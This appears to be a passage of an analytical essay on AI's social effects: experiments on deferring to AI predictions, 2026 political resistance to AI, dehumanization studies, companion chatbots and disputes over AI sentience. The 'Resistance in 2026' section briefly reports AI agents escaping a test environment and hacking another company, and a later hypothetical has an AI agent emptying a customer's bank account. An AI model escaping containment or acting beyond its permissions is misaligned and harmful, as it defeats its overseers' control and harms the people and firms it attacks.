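A social singularity requires predictions to change behaviour. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,305 people, that tested a small version of this. The experiments used Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take Box B alone or take it together with Box A, which held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The prediction was already final, so taking both boxes always brought $1 more.

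The researchers had in fact fixed the predictions in advance. For comparison, they told some participants that a random device had filled Box B. A third experiment used imaginary choices, such as whether to turn down a job interview because another employer's AI might have predicted that you would accept it. That employer had already decided, so turning down the interview could only lose you a chance at a job.

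| Experiment | Gave up the sure gain when AI predicted | Gave it up in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | 41.0% | 26.0% (random device) |
| Second (601 people), choice only | 45.0% | 15.3% (random device) |
| Second, after trying out the system | 42.0% | 15.3% (random device) |
| Third (303 people), imaginary situations | 26.7% | 10.6% (no prediction) |

Naito and Shirado report that this cost participants between 10.7% and 42.9% of their earnings. About 43% of the people in the AI groups gave up $1, for an average loss of 43 cents per person. That is 10.7% of the $4 they could have had if Box B was full, and 42.9% of the $1 they could have had if it was empty. But about 18% of the people in the random groups also gave up the dollar, so the mention of AI accounts for only around 25 cents of the average loss.

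One explanation is that people treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If they think the AI is right with probability *q*, they expect 3*q* from taking Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *q*) from taking both, so Box B alone looks better if *q* is above two-thirds. But in the second experiment, people in the AI groups put its accuracy at only about 62% on average, and those who gave up the dollar were about as confident in the AI as those who kept it. Belief in the AI's accuracy therefore can't be the whole explanation. Naito and Shirado think people also differ in how strongly they feel that what they do must match what they expected to do.

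The effect also occurs when a human expert makes the prediction. In the imaginary situations, 36.6% of people gave up the sure gain in that case, a larger share than when an AI made the prediction.

In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share of this group who took only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the participants may just have learned that Box B was empty and taken both boxes to get the dollar in the other one.

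These experiments show that some people will give up a small gain because a machine has supposedly predicted their next choice. Expecting AGI is different because it is a belief about the world, and acting on it may be sensible. For example, a student who avoids a profession that AI will take over has made a good decision. So we can't infer from these experiments whether people who expect AGI study different subjects, save less or put off having children.

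Expectations have clearly affected investment. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the value of the American stock market depends on hopes for AI. But investors can expect AI to be very profitable without expecting AGI, so the belief Jedlička has in mind accounts for only part of this effect.

### Resistance in 2026

Events in 2026 make it hard to argue that societies will accept AI passively. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026).

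Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March and went much further in September. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Part of the bill's definition of superintelligence is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what most people mean by AGI. The bill is therefore a good example of people reacting to AGI before they agree that it exists. When Sanders announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described its level of support as unclear, and it has not become law.

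Two lawsuits followed in November. Four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups rely on a state law against unfair competition and cite recent cyberattacks and the risk of permanently losing control of AI. California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days later. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from risky ones. He is not asking for a halt to development. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

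Voters may have had more effect than any of these. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that in the midterm elections on November 3, they approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to rein in data centres. Texas elected a governor who wants to keep a moratorium on building them until the state passes new laws. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the data centre capacity planned in the US for 2028 could face delays, though most political analysts don't expect permanent bans.

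The industry fought back, as Jedlička's theory predicts, by funding super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans these groups backed lost. How much AI contributed to these defeats is uncertain. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day had records favourable to AI. That means little without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, and voters also cared about President Trump, corruption and the cost of living.

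These events support Jedlička's claim that people will resist, but they don't yet amount to a social singularity. The letter, the bill and the nonprofits' lawsuit were partly about AI that doesn't exist yet, but by early December none of them had stopped development. The votes on data centres could delay it, but Curi reports that voters were worried mainly about costs and resources. If people delay development because they want cheaper electricity, that is negative feedback, but it doesn't result from expecting AGI.

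The resistance also had little to do with trust or shared belief. Cancelling a data centre due to open in 2028 won't stop anyone from using today's chatbots to fake an apology. People can see a building site, find out who owns it and vote on it, but they can't vote against a gradual loss of trust in letters from strangers. A ban on counterfeit people, like the one Dennett proposed, would address such harms more directly.

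Resistance is a form of cooperation, since campaigners make sacrifices that benefit others. If AI makes it harder to know how many people share a grievance, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo fear, it could weaken the public reaction that Jedlička relies on. The successful campaigns of 2026 suggest that this had not happened to a serious degree in the US, though these campaigns had a local target, where neighbours could meet in person.

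### Whether competition defeats resistance

Kulveit and colleagues could accept that people will resist but reply that competition will defeat their resistance. They could cite Japan's return to firearms under threat from the West. *Pacing the Frontier* similarly says that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", and Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing their lead to China.

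Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both race than if they both slow down.

For some labs, racing alone may be worth only 2.5, because they also fear losing control of their own AI. Such a lab will slow down if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. Like the players who heard the same note read aloud, these labs need common knowledge of what the others will do. Better ways to check on rivals could provide it, which is one reason to take the letter's request for tools seriously. In the true prisoner's dilemma, checking achieves nothing without penalties, but a penalty of more than 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for either lab. American law can impose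 such a penalty on American companies but not directly on Chinese ones, so the Sanders and Casar bill also calls for international agreements and export controls.

The objection about competition is weaker for politics within a country. Kulveit and colleagues think people lose influence as governments and companies stop needing them. But before AGI, governments still need taxpayers and most companies still need workers, so strikes and elections still give people influence. If resistance is going to work, it will probably have to happen before AGI.

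Competition also affects social harms that don't involve a race between labs. Many job applicants might prefer a world where nobody used AI to write cover letters, but each has a reason to use it. An employer can change this by meeting applicants in person, so some of these small contests are much easier to end than the AI race between the US and China.

### What would show who is right

The data centres that open in 2028 will provide one test. If Texas delays construction and companies build the same capacity in another state or abroad, competition will have moved AI development without slowing it. If total capacity falls well short of current plans, and shortages of power or equipment don't explain it, resistance will have worked. A harder test would come if the US passed strict limits and a Chinese lab then took the lead. It would be strong evidence for Jedlička's view if the US kept the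 limits, and would support Kulveit and colleagues if it dropped them.

Neither result would show whether resistance protects trust. To find out, researchers would need to compare places that require companies to label AI-generated messages with similar places that don't, and see whether people in the places with labels remain more willing to trust strangers. They would also need measurements of trust from before the rules began, since places where people already trust their governments may pass such laws sooner.

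Researchers could test whether expecting AGI changes people's lives by asking the same people every year when they think it will arrive, what they are studying, how much they save and whether they plan to have children. Announcements like the one Jensen Huang made in September 2026 would help, because they may change some people's expectations without changing what AI can do for them. If those people then changed their plans more than similar people who never heard the announcement, the change in expectations would be the likely cause.

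## Does humanlike AI lower people's regard for one another?

People accept an apology or join a campaign partly because they think other people's feelings matter. Some psychologists suspect that humanlike AI weakens this belief without anyone choosing to treat others worse. Others have found signs that machines make people value one another more. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from short online surveys.

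### How a machine could make people seem less human

People's opinion of a group often shifts towards whichever example is on their mind. Thinking about a politician in a scandal, for instance, makes them trust politicians in general less. Psychologists call this assimilation. An extreme example can have the opposite effect, called contrast. After thinking about Michael Jordan, people rate themselves as less athletic, because they measure themselves against him.

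According to Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, when an AI seems to have feelings, people see it as close enough to human that it affects how they judge humans. Because they still think it has much less of a mind than a person does, it lowers their judgment of people. Kim and McGill call this assimilation-induced dehumanization.

The theory predicts the most harm from AI that seems partly human. Suppose people would rate a typical stranger at 85 on a scale from 0 (a mindless object) to 100 (a mature human) if they never thought about machines. They rate an unemotional AI at 27, and it makes up 3% of their judgment of people. The stranger's rating is then 0.97 × 85 + 0.03 × 27, or about 83. An AI that seems to feel might be rated 41 but make up 16% of the judgment, which lowers the stranger's rating to about 78. These weights are only illustrative. The further drop occurs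 only because the AI counts for more, since its higher rating alone would have raised the stranger's slightly. If people came to rate AI at 85 too, the stranger's rating would return to 85.

### The five studies

Kim and McGill ran five main studies online. In the first two, participants watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour, and read that the robot was for search and rescue. Participants in the first study then said how much they supported replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking warehouse workers' every movement with a wristband. In the second and third studies, participants rated how well descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot" fit people in general.

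The table gives the main comparison from each study. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | AI that seemed more emotional | Comparison | Outcome | Averages | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (195 people) | Dancing robot | Same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7) | 3.04 and 2.64 | 0.38 |
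| 2 (451 people) | Dancing robot | Same robot doing parkour | Dehumanization of people (1–7) | 3.32 and 2.99 | 0.32 |
| 3 (651 people) | AI therapist | Program that summarises surveys | Dehumanization of people (1–7) | 3.12 and 2.86 | 0.21 |
| 4 (280 people) | Article on AI's emotional intelligence | Article on AI's emotional limits | Humanness of a typical person (0–100) | 77.8 and 83.4 | 0.27 |
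| 5 (331 people) | Assistant that responds to customers' emotions | Assistant that summarises customers' details | Humanness of a call-centre operator (0–100) | 83.7 and 88.3 | 0.23 |

In every study, more emotional AI was associated with lower regard for people or harsher treatment of them. The last two studies also gave participants a choice with real consequences. In the fourth, they read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose whether they would want a $25 gift card from Amazon or Costco if they won a draw. Of those who had read about emotionally intelligent AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In the fifth, participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to a campaign for the mental health of customer service staff. After reading about the more emotional assistant, 37% donated, compared with 50% after reading about the less emotional one.

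### When the effect reverses or fails

Some participants in the second study also read that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Among them, those who watched it dance dehumanized people less than those who watched it do parkour (2.83 and 3.16, *d* = −0.37). Kim and McGill think the superhuman eyesight reminded participants that the robot was not human, so they contrasted people with it. This result counts against the simpler explanation that people look worse when a machine outperforms them, because superhuman eyesight should then have increased dehumanization.

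An AI that seems only clever doesn't have the effect either. The third study included a medical diagnosis program, which participants thought was better at planning and reasoning than the survey program but no more able to feel. Those who read about it scored 2.92 for dehumanization, which is not reliably different from 2.86. The AI therapist did have an effect, mainly on whether people seemed cold and mechanical, but it didn't reliably affect whether they seemed crude or lacking in self-control. This fits the theory well, because the therapist differed from the other programs most in its apparent ability to feel.

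So the theory implies that an AI companion would do more harm than an AI that writes code. But many chatbots sound sympathetic and can also do things no human can, such as answer in dozens of languages within seconds. We can't tell from the theory whether people would see such a chatbot as a slightly inferior person or as something else entirely. Kim and McGill also deliberately avoided robots with realistic skin and hair. They suspect that a very lifelike robot might threaten people's sense of being special and so make them defend one another's humanity.

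### Less human than what?

All five studies compared one machine with another, so they can't show whether an emotional AI lowers people's regard for one another or an unemotional one raises it. Some of the comparison texts could well have raised it. In the fourth study, participants given the comparison text read that AI lacks "intrinsic human empathy and intuition", which is a compliment to humans. In the fifth, the comparison assistant prepared notes for the customer's conversation with a human operator, which reminded participants of the people they could later help. Enthusiasm for AI might also make someone warmer towards Amazon, a technology company, without changing their view of its workers.

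A study in the appendix to *AI-induced dehumanization* did include products without AI. Its 844 participants read about a furniture-shopping website and said how many of 5,000 points, worth about $50, they would give to a housing charity. A humanlike mascot called Mango introduced the website to some of them.

| Website | Points donated with humanlike features | Points donated without them |
|---|---|---|
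| With AI | 1,318 | 1,716 |
| Without AI | 1,641 | 1,401 |

Kim and McGill emphasise that people donated less when the AI was humanlike than when it wasn't. But people who saw a website with no AI or mascot donated only 83 points more than those who saw the humanlike AI. Much of the gap between the two AI groups seems to come from unusually high donations by people who saw the non-humanlike AI.

Another study in the appendix, which used the Amazon gift card again with 127 people, supports Kim and McGill better. Among those who had read about emotional AI, 93% chose Amazon, compared with 74% of the others. In a pretest with 40 people who read only about Amazon's working conditions, 80% chose Amazon, so reading about emotional AI did seem to make people more willing to choose it. But the pretest was so small that the difference between 80% and 93% could be chance.

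The effects are also small for studies of this size. If the true effects on ratings of people are as small as the fourth and fifth studies measured, each study had only about a 60% chance of detecting its effect, and there was about a one in three chance that both would. Kim and McGill registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked analyses for their results. Still, a large replication by other researchers would provide more evidence than another small study.

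Participants in the first study thought neither robot could feel much. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the dancing robot's capacity to feel at 1.76 and the parkour robot's at 1.45. Such a small difference seems unlikely to have brought a machine close to the human category, so something else about the videos may have contributed.

### Machines that bring people together

Some psychologists had found effects in the opposite direction before ChatGPT appeared. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) suggested that the differences between people look smaller next to a robot. Christians and Muslims, for example, believe different things, but both are made of flesh and blood. They call a feeling of closeness to all other humans panhumanism, and tested the idea in six studies with 3,312 people.

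In one study, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking over more jobs or that they were a passing fad. Those who read that robots were taking over more jobs named slightly fewer groups they would refuse to live near, such as immigrants or people of another race (on average 0.38 out of four groups, compared with 0.59 for the other readers, *d* = 0.22). In another study, 729 people divided bonuses among workers in an imaginary community. When everyone in the community was human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers, out of an average bonus of about $100. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29.

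A third study is less convincing. Its 599 participants rated how they would feel about people from various groups as a doctor, a politician or their child's spouse. Ratings were 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale when participants also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles. But people may seem more acceptable in these roles when compared with a robot, so participants may have used the scale differently without becoming less prejudiced. In a fourth study, writing about the growing robot workforce led people to identify with one more group, on average, than writing about breakfast or an anxious moment, but it had no overall effect on prejudice.

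*The AI Effect* (2023) is based on a similar idea. In its main experiment, as described in Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable abilities of trees, then rated how essential 20 traits were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits they thought machines lacked, such as love, humour, morality and relationships, but they didn't give lower ratings to traits that AI shares, such as logic and language. Santoro and Monin, who ran the experiment, expect that people may come to care more about human connection as AI improves.

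These results don't directly contradict Kim and McGill's, because the two sets of findings concern different attitudes. Someone can believe that love is essential to being human and still doubt that a call-centre operator has much of an inner life. They might think less of people who seem cold, because they now consider warmth more important. Someone can also feel closer to people of other religions while thinking that people in general have slightly less of a mind.

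The type of machine may also matter. The robots in Jackson and colleagues' studies were mostly workers who might take people's jobs, which gave participants a reason to see them as outsiders. An AI companion that remembers your birthday doesn't give you that reason. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT's release, when humour and personality were safer examples of things machines lacked. They ask whether people who use chatbots every day still feel any need to stress what makes humans different. Pilyoung's *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind* summarises a later study in which people exposed to ChatGPT questioned how special the human mind was, including its capacity to feel.

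### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

Talking to a chatbot every day is very different from watching a robot dance. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished.

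The two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, in social health (such as friendships and a sense of belonging), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week and after two, but not at the end. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, only 22% of respondents from the chatbot group said they had kept using it after the study, compared with 62% for the word games.

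Guingrich and Graziano think these averages obscure an important pattern. People who wanted company more at the start tended to anthropomorphize the chatbot more, crediting it with humanlike qualities such as feelings and consciousness (a correlation of 0.40). Those who anthropomorphized it more also tended to say it had affected their social life more (0.52). Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the chatbot affects people's relationships because people see a mind in it, and that this may be a cause for concern.

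However, the people who anthropomorphized the chatbot most reported the most positive effects on their relationships. This is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing a mind in a machine made other people seem less human. But it is only weak evidence of a benefit, because the researchers decided who got the chatbot but not who would see a mind in it, and people who enjoy a chatbot may rate everything about it highly. The separate measure of social health, which didn't ask about the chatbot, had no reliable link with anthropomorphism.

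The trial makes it unlikely that ten minutes a day greatly damages a typical user's social life within three weeks. It could easily have missed small effects. With about 78 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.45 but only about a one in three chance of detecting one of 0.25, which is typical of Kim and McGill's results. Its questions were also about participants' own friends and family, so it could have missed a decline in concern for other people, such as warehouse workers.

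### Do habits formed with AI carry over to people?

Another worry is how people behave towards machines. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. The machines included chatbots, robots and virtual characters.

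People were clearly less generous and helpful towards machines than towards humans (an effect size of −0.65). About three-quarters of people dealing with a human were more generous and helpful than the average person dealing with a machine. For instance, people shared less money with machines in dictator games, where one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. They also felt less guilt and acted less morally towards machines (−0.38). But they trusted machines about as much as humans, revealed as much about themselves, and adapted to them as readily. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value machines as highly as humans for what they can do, but not for their own sake.

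The results on generosity come from only nine studies and those on morality from eight. The combined studies date from 2003 to 2024, so many of the machines were much less capable than current chatbots.

Giving less money to a machine than to a person may be sensible, since a computer has no use for it. It would matter for society if people who got used to giving machines orders without thanks started treating waiters and colleagues the same way. *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) argues that habits people form with language models spread into their relationships with others. The meta-analysis can't be used to test this claim, because it measures how people treat machines and not how they treat people afterwards.

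The worst habits people form with chatbots may be the least likely to spread to how they treat each other. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people who see a mind in a chatbot use the same social skills with it as they would with a person, and that this practice carries over. If so, being rude to a chatbot wouldn't affect how someone treats people if they see it as a tool. Those who see it as a friend would be practising how to treat people, but they would probably also be kinder to it. The most dangerous product would be one that feels like a person to its users but tolerates any abuse, because they could then practise being cruel to people.

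People could also suffer from this difference in treatment even if no habit spreads. In some of the studies that Zhou and colleagues combined, the supposedly human partner was also a program, so participants must have been reacting to what they believed about their partner. A customer who mistakes a support worker for a chatbot may therefore treat the worker less considerately. This would become more common as chatbots get harder to tell from people, though Zhu and Molnar's experiment with emails found little suspicion of this kind in 2024.

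Testing whether habits carry over from AI to people would require a study in which people talk to an AI for some time and then deal with strangers. Kim and McGill's participants only watched videos or read descriptions before the researchers measured how they treated other people. Guingrich and Graziano studied people who had real conversations with an AI, but did not measure how they treated strangers.

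### The report that chatbots make people robotic

In August 2026, the technology website Futurism published *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (Tangermann, 2026), a story about a paper in the journal *AI & Society*. Three researchers in marketing, media and management, including Inci Toral-Manson of the University of Birmingham, wrote the paper. They use the term "robotoid humanness" for a gradual change in which customers feel most competent when they speak and act in ways that suit a machine.

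They say this happens in three stages. First, a customer starts to treat a service robot as a social partner. The robot then builds a distorted picture of the customer from statistics and reflects it back. Finally, the customer adapts to that picture. The argument relies on mirroring, the well-known tendency of people to imitate whoever they are talking to.

The paper proposes a theory but doesn't test it, as Tangermann acknowledges further down in the story. The University of Birmingham's press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, overstated this by saying the research "has found" that humanlike robots can reshape how customers see themselves. The story's headline then presented the untested idea as an alarming study.

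People could plausibly come to mirror the machines they talk to. Many already use short, simple phrases with automated phone systems. But mirroring wouldn't necessarily make people cold or mechanical, because they would imitate whatever manner the machine has. Most chatbots are patient and polite, so people who mirror them might become more patient and polite too.

### From a short survey to a society

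Kim and McGill's studies are better evidence than this because they randomly assigned people to see one machine or another. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, what they saw probably caused the difference. But participants answered within minutes, so the data support no more than Kim and McGill's claim that brief exposure changed people's attitudes "at least transiently". Kim goes further in LSE's press release, *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, saying that AI "can quietly reshape how we see and treat one another".

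How much a small effect matters depends on how quickly it fades. Suppose talking to an emotional AI lowers someone's rating of other people by 5 points, and half of any drop wears off by the next day. With daily use, the drop levels off at 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 points. If each drop wears off within an hour, daily use has no cumulative effect. People may also react less as the novelty fades. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study in which 118 people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and liked it less over time.

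Participants in these surveys also lacked information that ordinary life provides, because they judged "a random stranger on the street" or an operator they had never spoken to. Most people would find it hard to think of an operator as an object after hearing them laugh, sigh or make a joke. The effect should therefore be strongest on how people regard those they affect but never meet, such as the warehouse workers who pack their orders. These are also the people who most need strangers to consider their feelings.

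An experiment can also be right about one cause while society moves in the opposite direction for other reasons. Experiments by Jackson and colleagues suggested that thinking about robots makes people less prejudiced. But *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020), a University of Alberta commentary, reports that when they compared 37 countries, those with the most robots per worker had become more prejudiced and more distrustful of foreigners over the previous 40 years. One likely reason is that automation tends to go with unemployment, for which politicians often blame immigrants. The comparison doesn't prove that robots caused the prejudice, since these countries differ in many other ways. But it is a reason not to predict a society's future from how people answer a survey after reading one article.

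Larger and longer trials are now possible. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, adjusting a language model's internal activity to create five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. This design lets researchers check whether warmer AI has larger effects. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a trial lasting several months, part of a project due to end in December 2026. It measures whether using language models changes how people see others and how willing they are to help or harm them, which is close to what a test of Kim and McGill's theory requires. Such trials also need a group of people who use no AI, because comparing different kinds of AI can show only whether one lowers people's regard for one another more than another does, not whether AI lowers it at all.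 People who use no AI are getting harder to find.

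## Could disagreement about AI minds divide societies?

People who cooperate with strangers usually agree, without discussing it, on who can be wronged and who can be blamed. Almost everyone thinks that hitting a child is wrong and that a hammer can't be held responsible for an injury. Conversational AI isn't clearly like either a child or a hammer, so people may disagree about whether someone did wrong even when they agree on what happened.

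Suppose Leila cancels the companion chatbot that her late father talked to every evening, and the company erases it. Her brother Omar believes the chatbot had feelings and thinks she was cruel, while Leila thinks he is mourning a computer program. Their disagreement about the chatbot leads them to blame each other, and relatives who take sides may do the same. Anna and Ben fell out in a similar way over Carl's honesty, but they could have found out what Carl did, whereas no generally accepted test can show whether a chatbot feels anything.

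People may also disagree about responsibility. If an AI agent empties a customer's bank account, some people may blame the agent, while others blame the bank that used it or the company that built it. Punishment does little to sustain cooperation if people can't agree on whom to punish.

All of this could happen even if the AI has no mind. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* observes that people already treat AI as conscious, and that this affects the world whether or not they are right.

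### Birch's prediction

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, told *The Guardian* in 2024 that there could be "huge social ruptures" over AI sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pleasure and pain. He described a split in which people who believe AI is sentient see others as cruelly exploiting it, and those others see them as deluded (quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project). He later said that some subcultures already regard their AIs as family members who deserve rights. *What if AI becomes conscious?*, a 2025 interview with Birch, warns that calls to give AI systems legal protection as persons may come soon.

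An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict?*, explains why people on both sides could feel strongly. People may form strong bonds with AI companions, some of which might ask for more freedom. But protecting AI could be expensive, because companies stand to gain trillions of dollars by owning AI workers and would lose this if the workers owned themselves. Others may fear that an AI with rights would be harder to control. The essay compares this to the American Civil War, in which the moral dispute over slavery was also a dispute about wealth and political power, though it describes a civil war over AI as very unlikely.

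Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, considers three possible futures: lasting scepticism, eventual acceptance, and a period of disagreement and confusion. He points out that recent disputes over abortion, women's rights and animal rights have divided people without leading to widespread violence.

Disagreement about animals may be the best comparison. People differ over what animals feel and how much it matters, yet vegetarians and butchers live peacefully as neighbors. Many people also love their dogs and eat pigs. The forum essay expects people to treat AI similarly, insisting on good treatment for their AI companions but ignoring the systems that work out of sight. This would be terrible if those systems could suffer, but it might prevent conflict because it would cost companies little.

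*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* questions whether Birch has shown that mistaken beliefs about AI consciousness will be a vast social problem. It argues that people can resist the illusion of a lasting companion behind a chat. The illusion could also harm people who don't believe the chatbot is conscious, since they can still depend on it.

The most dangerous version of the conflict requires AI workers valuable enough to fight over, which probably means AI that can do most human jobs. By then, many people would say AGI exists. Before AGI, quarrels like Leila and Omar's seem more likely, as do bitter arguments online and in politics.

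### What researchers and the public believe

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. By subjective experience they meant perceiving or feeling things from a point of view of one's own. Some participants estimated the chance that AI would have it by a given date, with these results:

| Chance that AI has subjective experience | Median AI researcher | Median American adult |
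|---|---|---|
| Already, in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The two groups gave similar answers on average, but people within each group disagreed widely. Estimates for 2034 had a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points in both groups, compared with 50 if half had answered 0% and half 100%. Specialists are also unsure. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), 67 experts in AI, philosophy and forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that someone will create a digital mind by 2030.

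Researchers and the public differed more about what an AI could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no ability on the list that most researchers thought required it. This disagreement could cause conflict as AI takes on more of these jobs, because some people will conclude that the AI must feel something and others that the job never required feeling.

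More recent surveys suggest that Americans have become less sympathetic to AI. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports a November 2026 survey of 1,344 American adults that repeated questions from 2021. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) gives further results.

| Share of American adults who | 2021 | 2026 |
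|---|---|---|
| Think some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |
| Say sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Think sentient AIs would harm people | 69% | 82% |

In 2026, 85% of respondents wanted AI to be subservient to humans, and only 31% supported giving it legal rights. The institute aims to extend moral concern to more beings, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this decline.

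These surveys can't establish Gault's claim that people dislike AI more the more they interact with it. Each survey had different respondents, and comparing 2021 with 2026 doesn't show whether heavy users dislike AI more than people who avoid it. News about job losses and cyberattacks could have turned both groups against it.

CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that one in three people worldwide think their AI might be conscious, based on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. People elsewhere may be more willing than Americans to believe that AI is conscious, but we can't conclude that from this figure, because "might be conscious" is a weaker claim than "is sentient".

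### How hard it is to convince people

Caviola describes two experiments in which people remained sceptical under conditions designed to persuade them. In one, participants could earn more money in a game by harming an AI, which then described its pain at length and begged them to stop. On a scale where 100 meant a human's capacity to suffer, they rated the AI's at 9.5 on average before the game and 15.1 afterwards, and most thought its pleas were pretence.

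In the other, participants imagined meeting a friendly colleague called Emma on a video call in the year 2200, then learning that she was an AI. The researchers told them that she was indistinguishable from a human and that all experts agreed she had real feelings. Even so, 70% thought an ant had more feelings than Emma. Imagining a year of regular contact with her barely changed this, and imagining that she was a digital copy of a human brain raised her average rating only to that of an ant.

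If people are this sceptical, believers in AI sentience may remain a small minority, which would make a rupture less likely. The second experiment also suggests that agreement among experts wouldn't end the dispute. But reading about Emma for a few minutes is very different from talking to her every day for years. Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika suggests that the people most likely to change their minds are those who already want company, and we can learn little about them from typical survey participants.

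### Caring about AI and fearing it

An AI product can make people both more protective of AI and more afraid of it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both, or neither.

Describing an AI as sentient increased moral concern for AI more than describing it as autonomous did. Describing it as autonomous had a stronger effect on how threatening AI seemed. The description of an AI as sentient also made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was larger than the effect of the autonomous description on how sentient it seemed. An advertisement that presents an AI companion as caring might therefore make it seem more independent than it is.

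Companies increasingly sell AI that talks warmly and also acts by itself. One person might mainly notice an assistant's kind words and want to protect it, while another using the same assistant might worry about what it can do without permission and want to restrain it. Pauketat and colleagues didn't test whether people divide this way. Autonomy also increased moral concern to some extent, so one person could easily have both reactions. Describing an AI as warm or autonomous didn't reliably change which policies people supported, which suggests that a new product or striking news story won't quickly divide people into political camps over these feelings.

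### Divided or only unsure?

Disagreement can be widespread without dividing a society. If 17% of Americans believe that some current AIs are sentient and the rest don't, two Americans chosen at random have a 28% chance of disagreeing (2 × 0.17 × 0.83), compared with a maximum of 50% if opinion were evenly split. Yet very few of these pairs have fallen out over it. For the disagreement to divide society, people would also have to care strongly about the question and belong to groups that already distrust each other.

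The fall in sympathy for AI has also brought some opinions closer to an even split. The share of pairs of people who disagree about whether sentient AIs deserve respect rose from 38% to 46% between 2021 and 2026. The share for welfare standards is now about 50%. But these questions are about sentient AIs, which most Americans think don't exist yet, so people have had little reason to act on their answers.

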